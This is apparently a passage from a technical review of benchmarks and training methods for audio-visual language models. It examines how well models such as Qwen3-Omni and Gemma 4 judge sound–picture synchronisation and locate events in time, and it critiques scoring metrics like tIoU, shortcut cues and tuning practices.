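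THUD has no human scores, so it is unclear how many of its clips are ambiguous. People would probably find most of the shifted clips easy, since the two-second shift is 16 times the delay at which viewers in the ITU's tests began to notice late sound.

A two-second shift is longer than the gap between the frames a model receives, spanning two frames at one frame per second and four at two. The shifts in the DAVE probe were also longer than the gap, since the smallest was four seconds and OmniVinci received 64 frames per clip, or about one a second for the longest clips. A low frame rate would be a good objection to testing omni-modal models on AV-SyncBench, where most offsets are smaller than the gap between the models' frames.

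### Evidence that newer models use timing

*Omni2Web* (September 2026) has the most encouraging result. It asks models to build websites from recordings in which the timing of the speech relative to the cursor carries information. When the sound was moved five seconds earlier or later in 300 of the tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 11.65 points lower and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus 13.73 points lower. Those drops are roughly a quarter of the models' scores on the full set with the sound in place, which were 47.5 and 49.1. A model that ignored the timing would have lost little or nothing.

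This doesn't show that these models would do well on THUD. They had to use timing to do a task, but they weren't asked whether the sound was late. A model can improve at one without improving at the other. The training that made Qwen3-Omni much better at Xu and colleagues' swap test left its judgements about synchronisation at chance. A five-second shift is also larger than the shifts in THUD.

There don't seem to be any published THUD scores for either model, or for the stronger ones released since. In May, the *When Vision Speaks for Sound* project page still listed the test data as "coming soon".

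## Can a model say when an event occurred?

On a question with four options, a model that places a sound three seconds late can still pick the right answer. Some newer benchmarks instead require the model to give times, so the size of its error can be measured.

### How to score a time

Most of these benchmarks score spans by tIoU. If the event lasts from $s$ to $e$ and the model answers $\hat{s}$ to $\hat{e}$, then

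$$\text{tIoU} = \frac{\max(0,\ \min(e, \hat{e}) - \max(s, \hat{s}))}{\max(e, \hat{e}) - \min(s, \hat{s})}.$$

If a dog barks from 12 to 16 seconds and the model answers 14 to 20, the temporal intersection over union (tIoU) is 2/8, or 0.25. An answer that doesn't overlap the event scores 0 however close it is, so "17 to 20" gets the same score as "50 to 53".

The same timing error lowers the score more for a short event than for a long one. An answer of the right length that is one second late scores 0.94 for a 30-second event, 0.6 for a 4-second event and 0.33 for a 2-second event. A low average can therefore come from small errors on short events as well as from large errors.

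The queries in *RVG-Bench* describe a moment indirectly, for example by referring to the action that caused a burglar to fall. Always answering "the whole video" would score an average of 9.6%, the target's average share of the video. Qwen3-Omni averaged 10.7%, slightly above this baseline, and Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 5.1%, about half of it. The best model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, reached 49.6%.

### Seven tasks in AVTRACE

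Zhang and colleagues built AVTRACE (September 2026) from twelve public datasets, including first-person kitchen videos, instructional videos and MUSIC-AVQA. It has 34,114 training examples, 3,500 for development and 7,000 for testing, with 1,000 test examples for each of seven tasks:

- **Onset.** When does a named sound start?
- **Span.** When does an event start and end?
- **Synchronisation.** Are the sound and the picture in time with each other?
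- **Next step.** After three steps of a procedure, what comes next? The clip stops before the answer appears.
- **Matching event.** Given a sound, when does the visible event that goes with it happen, and what is it? Some questions go from picture to sound.
- **Chain of steps.** What are all the steps in the clip, in order and with their times?
- **Before and after.** When does a named event happen, when does the event next to it happen, and what is that second event?

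They tested five open models and then trained one of them, Google's small Gemma 4 E4B, on the training examples. The training changed only 1.7% of the model's parameters. The two trained versions had similar scores, and the table shows one of them.

| Task | Measure | Qwen3-Omni | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Within one second | 42.6% | 27.3% | 44.0% |
| Span | Spans matched at tIoU 0.5 (F1) | 26.5% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
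| Synchronisation | Accuracy | 43.5% | 46.9% | 57.6% |
| Next step | Word overlap | 48.6% | 38.1% | 53.9% |
| Matching event | Time and description | 37.3% | 15.5% | 31.8% |
| Chain of steps | Steps matched (F1) | 6.5% | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| Before and after | Both times and description | 2.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

F1 is a score that falls both when a model misses a true span and when it adds a false one. The "matching event" score is the square root of tIoU times word overlap. The "before and after" score multiplies three things together:

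$$J = \sqrt{\text{tIoU}_{\text{named}} \times \text{tIoU}_{\text{neighbour}}} \times \text{word overlap}.$$

A model with 0.5 on all three would score only 0.25, so some of the very low numbers in the last row come from the multiplication. Qwen3-Omni averaged 0.156 and 0.125 on the two times and 0.250 on the wording, which are also poor but not as low as 2.0%.

Word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. "Wash the mug" and "rinse the cup" share only the word "the", so their overlap is 0.33. The chain task counts a step only if its tIoU and word overlap both reach 0.5, so a model that timed the rinsing perfectly would fail the step if it wrote "wash the mug" instead of "rinse the cup". The near-zero chain scores are therefore weak evidence about timing. They are no evidence about order either, because at least 97% of each model's answers matched at most one step, and order can only be judged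 when two or more steps match.

The models also didn't receive the same material. Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and InteractiveOmni, got only the first 30 seconds of each clip, while half of the clips in the span task's full pool are longer than 110 seconds. On development clips, the trained Gemma scored 48.6% on the span task when clips lasted 10 to 20 seconds, but 5.1% when they lasted 45 seconds or more. Clips of different lengths come from different sources, so length may not fully explain the drop, but Gemma couldn't locate events that occurred after the 30-second cutoff.

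### Judging synchronisation without timing

On AVTRACE's synchronisation task, always answering "no" would score 55.6%. All five models scored lower, from 41.4% to 49.7%.

Three of them, Qwen3-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5, seem to have answered "yes" by default. Each gave an unusable answer to between 2% and 8% of the questions, which the scoring counts as wrong. On the rest, each was right about 45% of the time, almost the same as the 44.4% it would have scored by always answering "yes". Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o also defaulted to "yes" on the accident clips.

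Training raised Gemma's accuracy from 46.9% to 57.6%, and the model learned to detect some difference between clips that were in time and clips that weren't. The trained model answered "yes" 36.4% of the time, which, combined with its accuracy, implies that it answered "yes" to about 43% of the clips that were in time and 31% of those that weren't. That 12-point gap over 1,000 clips is too large to be luck. Accuracy alone would not have established this, because 57.6% is only two points above the baseline, with a margin of error of about three, so the gain could have come from a better-chosen default answer.

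The model may have learned to detect speech. Zhang and colleagues made the out-of-time clips by moving the whole soundtrack, moving part of it, replacing part of it, or splicing clips together. If the source video contained audible speech, they discarded the versions with moved sound, which they describe as a cautious choice. They still used speech videos for in-time clips and for some clips with replaced sound, so audible speech could be a clue that a clip is in time. One of the task's ten sources is a collection made for detecting who is speaking.

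A model can therefore learn that audible speech makes "yes" more likely. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 test clips contained speech, 200 of them in time and 100 not. A model that answered "yes" whenever it heard a voice, and "no" otherwise, would be right on the 200 in-time clips with speech and the 456 out-of-time clips without it. It would score 65.6%, well above the trained Gemma, without comparing sound and picture. This shortcut may work less well with the real numbers, but the direction of the bias is clear.

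The frame-rate tests support the same conclusion. On 500 development clips, the trained Gemma judged synchronisation best (61.6%) when it received one frame every eight seconds, and scored 57.6% at two frames per second. This difference could be due to chance, but a model that compared the sound with the picture should do better with 16 times as many frames, and this one did not. Sparse frames might be enough to detect a few of the edits, such as a replaced sound that doesn't suit the scene, but not a shift of half a second.

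Splitting the scores into clips with and without speech would show how much of the gain comes from the clue. Splitting them by type of edit would also help, and Zhang and colleagues note that they haven't done this.

### References that a tested model helped to make

Qwen3-Omni helped make the reference answers for most of AVTRACE and was then one of the models tested on them. For onsets, where the original datasets often gave only a rough window, it supplied the time from the clip's audio. For matching events, it chose the event, its time window and its description. It also checked and corrected the steps in the chains and adjusted the named events in the "before and after" task. In the synchronisation task, it only detected speech, because the edits themselves determined the right answers.

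Of the five untrained models, Qwen3-Omni did best on every task except synchronisation. This would be expected if the references suited it, but it is also the largest of the five and may simply be the best. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right without a set of references that people have checked.

Some of the questions in the span task also favour Qwen3-Omni, even though their times come from the original annotations. Qwen3-Omni scored 26.5% on this task, against 9.1% for the next best untrained model. But for two of the source datasets, the researchers drafted one question about the sound and another about the picture, then kept whichever one Qwen3-Omni had located better.

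The onset scores also cast doubt on the reference times. Qwen3-Omni probably supplied most of them, yet its test answers were more than a second away from the references 57% of the time. The prompts differed, and the researchers had added unrelated footage before some clips, which may explain some of these differences. But a model whose answers differ this often from its own earlier estimates is a poor source of references, and even a perfect model would lose marks wherever a reference is wrong.

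In each of 18 rounds, reviewers inspected a sample of 224 examples and used what they found to fix the procedure. That should have removed systematic faults, but nobody verified the individual answers.

### Giving the model the time or the event

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FAVE*, tested twelve models without asking any of them to write down a time. Their benchmark has three parts:

- **Alignment.** The model gets a description of what is visible at some moment and a question about what is audible then, or the reverse. The prompt tells it to find the moment first. It answers in its own words.
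- **Event relations.** The model gets descriptions of one or two events. It has to choose which came first, whether the two were adjacent, or whether an event falls in the first or second half of the video. Each question has two options, so the chance level is 50%.
- **Moment captioning.** The model gets a start and an end time and has to describe what someone would see and hear between them.

The videos come from QVHighlights, an older collection for finding moments in online videos. Software cut each video into shots, described the pictures and transcribed the speech. GPT-4 then picked out events that lasted more than five seconds and needed both sound and picture to understand. A Gemini model screened the resulting questions, and 15 annotators checked the remaining questions in two rounds, agreeing about 85% of the time.

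The screening model rejected any pair of events whose order a reader could guess from the descriptions, such as preparing food and then eating it. In a sample of 200 wrong answers to the relation questions, only 5% came from relying on the expected order of events.

GPT-3.5 scored the open answers from 1 to 5. To check these scores, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o score 50 answers per task too. The two models were within one point of each other on 80% to 88% of the answers. Two raters who scored at random would be that close 52% of the time, and a one-point difference can separate "reasonable" from "mostly correct", so this agreement is weaker evidence of reliable scoring than it may seem.

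The models did significantly worse when they had to go from a sound to the picture than from a picture to the sound. GPT-4o sorted 200 poor answers from the alignment part and judged that 35.5% had the right kind of content but from the wrong stretch of the video, and that another 32% had the facts wrong. In moment captioning, 37% of 100 poor answers came from the wrong stretch. On the relation questions, 70.5% of the failures fall under "temporal reasoning error", but this mostly restates that the model got the order wrong.

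FAVE relies heavily on speech. Lu and colleagues built its questions from transcripts and added some other sounds by hand, because they considered sound-description models too unreliable. FAVE's events last more than five seconds, so the test is also about as coarse as DAVE.

*AVTime* (2026) introduces 300 videos with hand-corrected timelines. A model writes a single timeline of the events in each video, which is scored on what happens at a given time, when a given event happens, and how two events relate in time. Sound and picture are scored separately. The relation between two events is computed from the model's own times, so a model can't get it right by guessing between "before" and "after".

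### Answers that come with evidence

In EvaOmni, a model has to answer multiple-choice questions about a video and list the intervals that support each answer, separately for the sound and for the picture. It gives these times in minutes and whole seconds. Hu and colleagues had five doctoral students write the 1,027 questions, which cover 392 videos of 1 to 12 minutes, and mark the correct evidence intervals for each.

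The researchers avoided videos with burnt-in subtitles and used only videos uploaded after January 2025, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. A second student reviewed every question, two more reviewed the disputed ones, and about 18% failed. The final set has three levels, with 436 questions about locating things, 438 about understanding them and 153 that need longer reasoning. Some in the last group require five or more separate pieces of evidence, or pieces at least four minutes apart.

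EvaOmni has two main scores besides accuracy. In both, $s$ is 1 if the chosen option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The coverage score counts how many of the marked intervals the model found:

$$\text{C.G.} = \frac{s}{2}\left(\frac{\text{audio intervals hit}}{\text{all audio intervals}} + \frac{\text{visual intervals hit}}{\text{all visual intervals}}\right).$$

Any overlap counts as a hit, even a single second. The bottleneck score uses the worse of the two tIoU values:

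$$\text{B.G.} = s \times \min(\text{tIoU}_{\text{audio}},\ \text{tIoU}_{\text{visual}}).$$

Suppose a coach shouts a name from 1:00 to 1:12 in a four-minute video, and the player is in view from 1:06 to 1:12. One model chooses the right option and gives 1:00 to 1:10 for the sound and 1:03 to 1:12 for the picture. Its tIoU values are 0.83 and 0.67, so it gets full coverage and a bottleneck score of 0.67. A second model chooses the same option but gives 0:00 to 4:00 for both. This interval overlaps both correct intervals, so the model also gets full coverage, but its tIoU values are 0.05 (12/240) and 0.025 (6/240), and its bottleneck score is 0.025.

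A coverage score can't distinguish a model that found the evidence from one that gave very long intervals, though the prompt tells models to keep the intervals as short as possible and Hu and colleagues describe coverage as a lenient measure.

The last column shows the bottleneck score divided by the accuracy, which is the average of the lower tIoU on the questions the model got right.

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Bottleneck | Lower tIoU when right |
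|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.8% | 96.0% | 94.3% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4% | 70.8% | 35.1% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.0% | 68.2% | 33.6% | 0.43 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Lite | 70.9% | 64.3% | 27.2% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 43.0% | 19.1% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 58.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% | 0.25 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8% | 48.4% | 20.5% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 25.2% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.02 |

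Qwen3-Omni's accuracy is the same as random guessing among four options. It was one of the two models used to screen the questions for shortcuts, which probably lowered its score. MiMo-V2.5 answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash but gave much more accurate times for events, so answering correctly and saying when an event occurred don't always go together.

Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the right answer 79.1% of the time on the hardest level, as well as it did on the others, but its bottleneck score fell from 49.1% on the easiest level to 12.3% on the hardest. Part of the drop comes from evidence the model didn't report. A model that perfectly reports three of five equal stretches of evidence gets a tIoU of only 0.6. The coverage scores suggest that when Gemini answered a hard question correctly, the evidence it listed touched about 62% of the marked evidence. It may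 have worked out the rest by eliminating options, as Hu and colleagues suggest, or it may have used the remaining evidence without listing it.

The human score of 94.3% seems too high to be a realistic ceiling. The participants had not written the questions and could pause and replay the videos, but ending a five-second interval one second early lowers the tIoU to 0.8. To average 0.97 on the worse of two intervals, they must have matched nearly every boundary to the second, even on questions with five or more pieces of evidence. In *RVG-Bench*, two people each marked 200 moments, and their average tIoU with the reference was 65.3%. Their task was harder because they also had to work out which moment the query meant. Normal agreement about where an event begins and ends probably lies between the two figures, which would make the gap between Gemini and people smaller than 59 points.

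### Failing to align, or failing to tell the time?

Poor timestamps have at least two possible causes. A model may fail to match sounds with the right pictures, or it may match them correctly but be bad at converting a position in its input into minutes and seconds.

The EvaOmni results show that models often use evidence they can't accurately place in time. MiMo-V2.5 chose the right option 72% of the time when both its intervals had a tIoU of at least 0.5, and 50% of the time when either fell below that. It scored only 27% to 30% when it had just the pictures or just the sound, so it was combining the two on many questions for which its intervals were poor. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88% with good intervals and 73% with poor ones. Many of these questions don't depend on precise timing, though, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model aligned sound and vision in time.

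Hu and colleagues also tested models with hints that included the marked intervals. MiMo-V2.5's score rose from 56.8% to 81.6% and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's from 58.2% to 85.1%. The hints also described the evidence in writing, so a model could have taken the answer from the descriptions. Hints with only the times would show whether the models' problem is finding the right moment.

*RVG-Bench* also runs the opposite test, telling the model what to look for and asking it to find the time. Average scores rose from 49.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash and from 44.4% to 63.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is close to the human figure. Gemini 3 Pro's unusually large gain may come partly from matching its own boundaries, because it had set those of the reference spans during construction and human reviewers changed only 12.7% of the spans they kept. The test is clearer for weak models. Even when told exactly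 what to find, Qwen2.5-Omni reached only 9.0%, still below the score for answering "the whole video".

Some of that weakness seems to lie in how models keep track of time. In AVTRACE's onset task, models have to identify when a sound starts, so the number of video frames shouldn't matter much. Yet the untrained Gemma 4 E4B came within one second of the correct time on 8.4% of the development questions with one frame every eight seconds, and on 26.4% with two frames per second. Gemma's software attaches a written time to each frame but not to the audio. The model may be using the frame times to estimate when the sound starts, which would be less precise with fewer frames. It may also be using the frames to look for the source of the sound, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

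*ChronusOmni* (2025) tries to make timing more accurate by placing written timestamps among both the audio and the video tokens. In *RVG-Bench* the resulting model averaged 23.4%, more than twice Qwen3-Omni's score. ChronusOmni was also trained specifically to locate events, so the timestamps can't explain the whole difference. The wording of the task can also matter. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni describe a clip's events before giving a time, its onset score rose by 6.8 points, but its scores on three other tasks fell.

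The frame rate is a less likely cause of errors in EvaOmni. Each model received one frame per second but the full soundtrack, so if sparse frames were the main limit, models should have located sounds in time much better than visible events. Six of the seven models did locate sounds better, but only by 0.7 to 3.7 points, and the seventh, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, did worse on sounds.

Other evidence suggests that models have trouble with more than reporting times. FAVE's alignment questions don't require a time, yet about a third of the poor answers came from the wrong part of the video. Yes-or-no questions about synchronisation don't require one either, nor does the cooking-narration test of temporal alignment, on which Qwen3-Omni was at chance. Replacing the soundtrack with a transcript that included written times made MiMo-V2.5's intervals in EvaOmni worse, although this also removed every sound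 that wasn't speech.

The small open models probably fail both at matching sounds to pictures and at giving the right times. For the strongest models, the published scores mix the two kinds of error, but EvaOmni's format could separate them without new questions, because a model reports separate times for the sound and the picture. Suppose a door slams from 12 to 16 seconds. A model that reports both the sound and the picture at 20 to 24 has matched them correctly, but its times are eight seconds late. A model that reports the sound at 12 to 16 and the picture at 20 to 24 has matched the sound to the wrong moment in the picture. Both get a bottleneck score of zero. Comparing the gap between the two reported intervals with the gap between the true ones would distinguish these cases. The 165 questions about matching content between the two streams would be the best place to start.

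## Why do models answer from vision, and does training for timing help?

When a model gives the wrong time for a sound or ignores it, the model may have either failed to recognise the sound or recognised it but left it out of the answer. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of several open models to find out which. They tested whether models use the soundtrack at all, not whether they know when sounds occur, but their results help explain why models fail to notice when a soundtrack runs two seconds late.

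### What happens inside the models

The researchers took clips from AudioCaps, a set of YouTube videos with human descriptions of their sounds. They left 250 clips unchanged and made 250 mismatched ones, using software to give each video a soundtrack whose description was very unlike the picture. Models had to describe what they saw and heard, and another language model scored their descriptions against the correct ones. Its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

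The small version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% for sound on the ordinary clips and 23% on the mismatched ones. One mismatched clip shows a helicopter flying over a city, while the soundtrack has a baby crying and a child talking. When asked what it heard, the model described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct". It also mentioned a child speaking in the background, so it had picked up some of the soundtrack.

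Selvakumar and colleagues took the model's internal representation of each slice of sound, at each of the model's processing layers, and converted it into the nearest word. Words such as "keyboard" and "horse" appeared in the last five layers when those sounds were in the clip. By this measure, the representations contained 61.4% of the correct sounds on the mismatched clips, although the model's descriptions scored only 23%. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the internal measure counts a sound if the right word turns up anywhere among many slices, whereas a description names only a few sounds.

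To find where the model loses sound information, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism through which each new word draws on earlier parts of the input. They stopped new words from attending to either the sound tokens or the picture tokens, over nine neighbouring layers at a time. If the description changed, the blocked tokens had been influencing it.

On ordinary clips, blocking the sound lowered the score for describing sounds by only about 10%, because the pictures were nearly as good a guide. On mismatched clips, blocking the sound cut the score by up to half, so the model was using the sound. But blocking the pictures in the model's last layers raised the score by about half, so the pictures had been interfering with its use of the sound, even though the prompt was only about the sound. Blocking the sound never improved the descriptions of the pictures.

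Selvakumar and colleagues describe this as a recovery to nearly the level of ordinary clips, which may be too generous. If the score started near 23%, a rise of half would bring it to about 35%, still far below 60%. The starting score may have been higher, though, because this test used a different prompt. The method also blocks only the direct route from the pictures. Most of the attention went to the prompt tokens, which could still carry information from the pictures, so the test may understate the influence of vision.

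The supplement to *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* repeats the experiment on two other models. Blocking the pictures helped VideoLLaMA 2.1 a lot and MiniCPM-o 2.6 less.

### Where the preference for vision comes from

The researchers suspected that omni-modal models inherit their preference for visual information from vision models. They had Qwen2.5-Omni describe the sounds in a clip. At each word, they gave the preceding text to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that received the video without sound, and checked how highly it ranked the word Qwen2.5-Omni had chosen next. For words about sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's choice was Qwen2.5-VL's top choice 66% of the time and among its top three 85% of the time. In the helicopter clip, the words about the helicopter were Qwen2.5-VL's top choices, but "child speaking" was not.

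InternOmni allows a clearer comparison because its developers built it directly from a vision model, InternVL. About 71% of InternOmni's words about sounds were InternVL's top prediction, and 90% were in its top three.

These figures overstate how much the models ignore the sound. Half of the clips were ordinary ones, where even a model that used the sound perfectly would write many words that the picture suggests. The vision model is also given the sentence so far, so it can easily predict what follows "the sound of a heli". Still, the figures show that adding sound to a vision model can change its answers surprisingly little.

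Ordinary training does little to stop models from answering from vision. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* measured how strongly the image and the sound each affected answers to questions about sound. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct, well-formatted answers increased the image's effect about twice as much as the sound's. When the image and sound agree, a model can earn the same reward using either one. If this explains the difference, training on clips where they disagree should help, and several teams have tried it.

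### Training on shifted soundtracks

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* trained Qwen3-Omni on edited clips like those in its THUD test. The model first learned to reproduce correct answers. It then went through preference training, which pairs a good answer with a bad one and makes the good one more likely. For one clip with an early soundtrack, the good answer placed the fall at about 5.0 seconds and the sound of the impact at about 3.1. In the bad answer, they were synchronized.

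Many of the examples paired an original clip with its shifted copy. The good answer for one was the bad answer for the other, so always answering "in sync", as Qwen3-Omni had tended to do, would be wrong for one of them. The final mix of 10,000 examples also included some about ordinary videos, to keep the model from losing its general skills.

| | Before training | First-stage training only | Both stages, final mix |
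|---|---|---|---|
| THUD synchronisation | 34.3% | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| VGGSoundSync (outside synchronisation test) | 36.8% | 46.7% | 56.4% |
| Video-MME (general video) | 69.2% | 43.8% | 70.1% |
| LVBench (very long videos) | 49.1% | 40.8% | 52.1% |
| WorldSense | 50.3% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Daily-Omni | 68.2% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

Always answering "in sync" would score about 33% on the THUD test, so 83.1% is a real improvement. The gain on VGGSoundSync, the outside test, was only two fifths as large. The model may have partly learned quirks of the accident clips and the team's edits, although VGGSoundSync also includes smaller offsets, which are harder to detect.

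The team reports that the average over the six tests rose from 51.3% to 63.3%. Of those 12 points, 11.4 came from the two synchronisation tests. The score on WorldSense didn't change, and the change on Daily-Omni amounts to about four questions. The three-point gain on LVBench may be due to chance, because the scores from different versions of the preference training ranged from 47.7% to 52.1%.

Training on shifted clips brought only marginal gains on muted and swapped ones. If the model had learned to compare the soundtrack with the picture, it should at least have detected silence. When the team added a small number of muted and swapped examples, the model ranked first among those tested on swapped clips and second on muted ones. Its average gain across the three kinds of edit was 28 points.

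The team concludes that judging a sound's timing, presence and source takes separate abilities. The prompts may also have affected the results, because only the timing prompt includes an instruction to compare the tracks. A model could have learned to compare them only when instructed to.

### Contrastive decoding

Jeong and colleagues changed how a model picks its answer, without any training. Their method, modality-shift contrastive decoding, is the one that improved OmniVinci's DAVE score by comparing an answer's original score $z$ with its scores after swaps in the sound ($z_A$), the pictures ($z_V$) or both ($z_{AV}$). The formula rests on a simple assumption about what each swap takes away:

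$$z - z_A = a_A + o_A, \qquad z - z_V = a_V + o_V, \qquad z - z_{AV} = o_A + o_V.$$

The $a$ terms are the support the answer loses when sound and picture no longer line up, and the $o$ terms are the support it loses because one stream is in the wrong order. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves only $a_A + a_V$. Half of that sum is the correction $\Delta z$, which the method multiplies by the strength $\alpha$ and adds to the original score.

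The assumption that the effects add up is convenient and probably not exactly true, but the correction for order matters. When Jeong and colleagues left out $z_{AV}$, OmniVinci's Daily-Omni score fell to 58.1%, below the 61.2% it gets without the method.

OmniVinci and video-SALMONN 2+ gained 5.5 and 3.0 points on DAVE, and 2.2 and 2.8 points on Daily-Omni with the full formula. Jeong and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on the same benchmarks they reported, which inflates these gains too. They tried 13 values, including zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so the average could not have come out worse. They kept the settings of four rival methods fixed, which makes the comparison with those methods unfair. But tuning doesn't explain all of the gains, because both models improved on DAVE and Daily-Omni over a wide range of $\alpha$ values.

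On Daily-Omni, OmniVinci answered about 26 more questions correctly, and 15 of them were about which sounds and visible events coincide. Such questions make up only a fifth of the benchmark, and OmniVinci's accuracy on them rose from 48.3% to 54.6%. Video-SALMONN 2+ improved on all six question families, with its largest gains on context (4.1 points) and the order of events (3.6 points).

Whether the method made OmniVinci better at following a moved sound is less clear. When Jeong and colleagues repeated their probe with shifted DAVE soundtracks, the model chose the newly correct action more often only if the sound had moved earlier. With a 16-second shift, the rate rose from 24.8% to 34.8% for sounds moved earlier but stayed at 36.9% for sounds moved later. Better use of timing should have helped in both directions. The method may instead have cancelled OmniVinci's apparent bias towards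 later actions, but this is a guess, because the clips differ between the two directions.

The method is also slower, because the model has to process every question four times. Answers took about 1.9 times as long for OmniVinci and 2.4 times as long for video-SALMONN 2+.

### Training sounds and pictures to line up

To find out why Qwen3-Omni so rarely followed a spoken phrase through all four versions of their swap test, Xu and colleagues examined the model's internal representations. From these, a linear formula could estimate when a slice of sound occurred in the clip with an average error of 9 seconds, and a slice of video with an average error of 6, compared with 29 for always guessing the same time. So the model keeps track of time in each stream. But when they matched each slice of sound to the slice of video with the most similar representation, and the reverse, the two were simultaneous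 only 13% of the time, even after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 1% for guessing.

Their method, SyncRA, trains this link directly. The model's software already divides a video into intervals of one or two seconds. At one chosen layer, SyncRA averages the sound tokens in each interval, does the same for the picture tokens, and reduces both averages to lists of 64 numbers. Let $s_{kj}$ be the similarity between the sound of interval $k$ and the pictures of interval $j$, scaled by a constant, in a video with $K$ intervals. The training objective is to minimise

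$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{kj}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{kk}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{jk}}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right pictures for a sound, and the second is the probability of picking the right sound for the pictures. In a 60-second video with one-second intervals, random guessing gives a loss of about 4.1 (the natural logarithm of 60). A model that always gives the right interval a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Xu and colleagues add a tenth of this loss to the usual loss for answering questions. The file's timing already pairs sounds with pictures, so nobody has to label any events.

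Four open models were each trained on 9,500 questions, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with SyncRA. SyncRA raised every model's score for getting all four versions right, by 5 points for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and by 28.5 for Qwen3-Omni. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five public benchmarks for all four models, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.3 points. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-Omni still scored 34% to 37% on the swap test after three times as much data or four times as much training, so too little training wasn't the only problem.

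The scores depend partly on the answer options. When Xu and colleagues removed the options and had Qwen3-Omni describe the scene instead, the share of phrases it got right in all four versions fell from 62.5% to about 34% after SyncRA training, and from 34% to about 13% after ordinary training.

Representations of simultaneous sound and pictures became alike. At the trained layer, the search found the right interval 97% of the time. It still did so when Xu and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with one from another video, which suggests that the model learned to match times regardless of what the sounds and pictures were. Matching times suits questions about what is on screen during a phrase, but it doesn't help a model tell whether a soundtrack is late, because a late sound matches the pictures it now plays over. That is probably why SyncRA left Qwen3-Omni's judgements about synchronisation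 at chance.

### Training on the wrong moments

To check what the gains came from, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-Omni with three altered objectives. The first matched whole soundtracks to whole videos. The second matched each sound to pictures from a different moment of the same video. The third matched sounds and pictures separately to a fixed code for the time, rather than to each other.

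| Training | All four swap versions right | Daily-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 74.9% |
| Ordinary | 34.0% | 75.9% |
| Whole clips matched | 31.8% | 78.7% |
| Wrong moments matched | 31.0% | 78.8% |
| Matched to time codes | 44.8% | 78.5% |
| SyncRA | 62.5% | 79.0% |

Training on the wrong moments raised the Daily-Omni score by 2.9 points over ordinary training, nearly as much as SyncRA's 3.1, while the swap score fell slightly. Perhaps any extra task that relates sounds to pictures helps a little, even with the wrong pairs. Models trained on correct and wrong timing therefore score almost the same on Daily-Omni, but differ by more than 30 points on the swap test.

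### Training a model to use the right modality

The researchers behind *Seeing What Should Be Heard* tried a repair that concerns which modality a model uses, with no timing involved. They take two examples with the same question but different answers, such as "Is there a cello sound?", and combine each image with each soundtrack. This makes four combinations, and in two of them the image and the sound support different answers. The researchers measure how much the model's preference between the answers changes when they swap the sound ($E_A$) and when they swap the image ($E_V$). For a question about sound, the index

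$$\text{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|}$$

should be 0. In the models they tested, it was about one half, so the image mattered as much as the sound.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni on such combinations from MUSIC-AVQA, labelling each by the sound or the image, depending on which the question asked about. On questions kept out of training, the index fell from 0.56 to 0.22. When image and sound disagreed, answers followed the sound 13.7 points more often. The effect carried over to AVQA's everyday videos, where this rate rose by 18 points.

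The IntentBench score, however, stayed at about 61%, within a point of where it started. In the StepFun team's tests, a vision model without any sound had scored within four points of that, so better use of sound could add little.

### Do broad scores track timing?

These scores may be flat or nearly flat because broad benchmarks don't require fine timing, or because the training improves something too narrow to help with ordinary questions.

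The THUD results fit both explanations. A model whose timing is off by two seconds can still answer most questions about events that last longer, so learning to detect a two-second offset wouldn't help much on Daily-Omni. But the training didn't carry over to muted clips either, which suggests that the skill was narrow. Training can also raise a synchronisation score through a clue unrelated to timing, as may have happened with speech in AVTRACE.

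SyncRA is the better test because it improves a skill that Daily-Omni is supposed to measure. A question about which scene is visible during a phrase has the same form as Daily-Omni's questions about events that happen at the same time, and most of the swap-test videos come from Daily-Omni. If Daily-Omni depended much on this skill, correct pairs should have helped far more than wrong ones.

Models with similar Daily-Omni scores can differ widely on the swap test. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-Omni scored 76.2% on Daily-Omni and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scored 75.8%. On the swap test, Qwen3-Omni got all four versions right 34% of the time and Nemotron 6%. The two scores are still somewhat related, since MiniCPM-o 4.5 led the four models on both tests.

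Correct timing does seem to help on broad benchmarks. Averaged over the five benchmarks, SyncRA beat the best of the altered objectives on every model, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. The altered objectives achieved at most 73% of SyncRA's gain on Qwen3-Omni and 25% on Qwen2.5-Omni, and they left MiniCPM-o worse than ordinary training did. OmniVinci's improvement on coinciding events is further evidence that better alignment helps with some questions.

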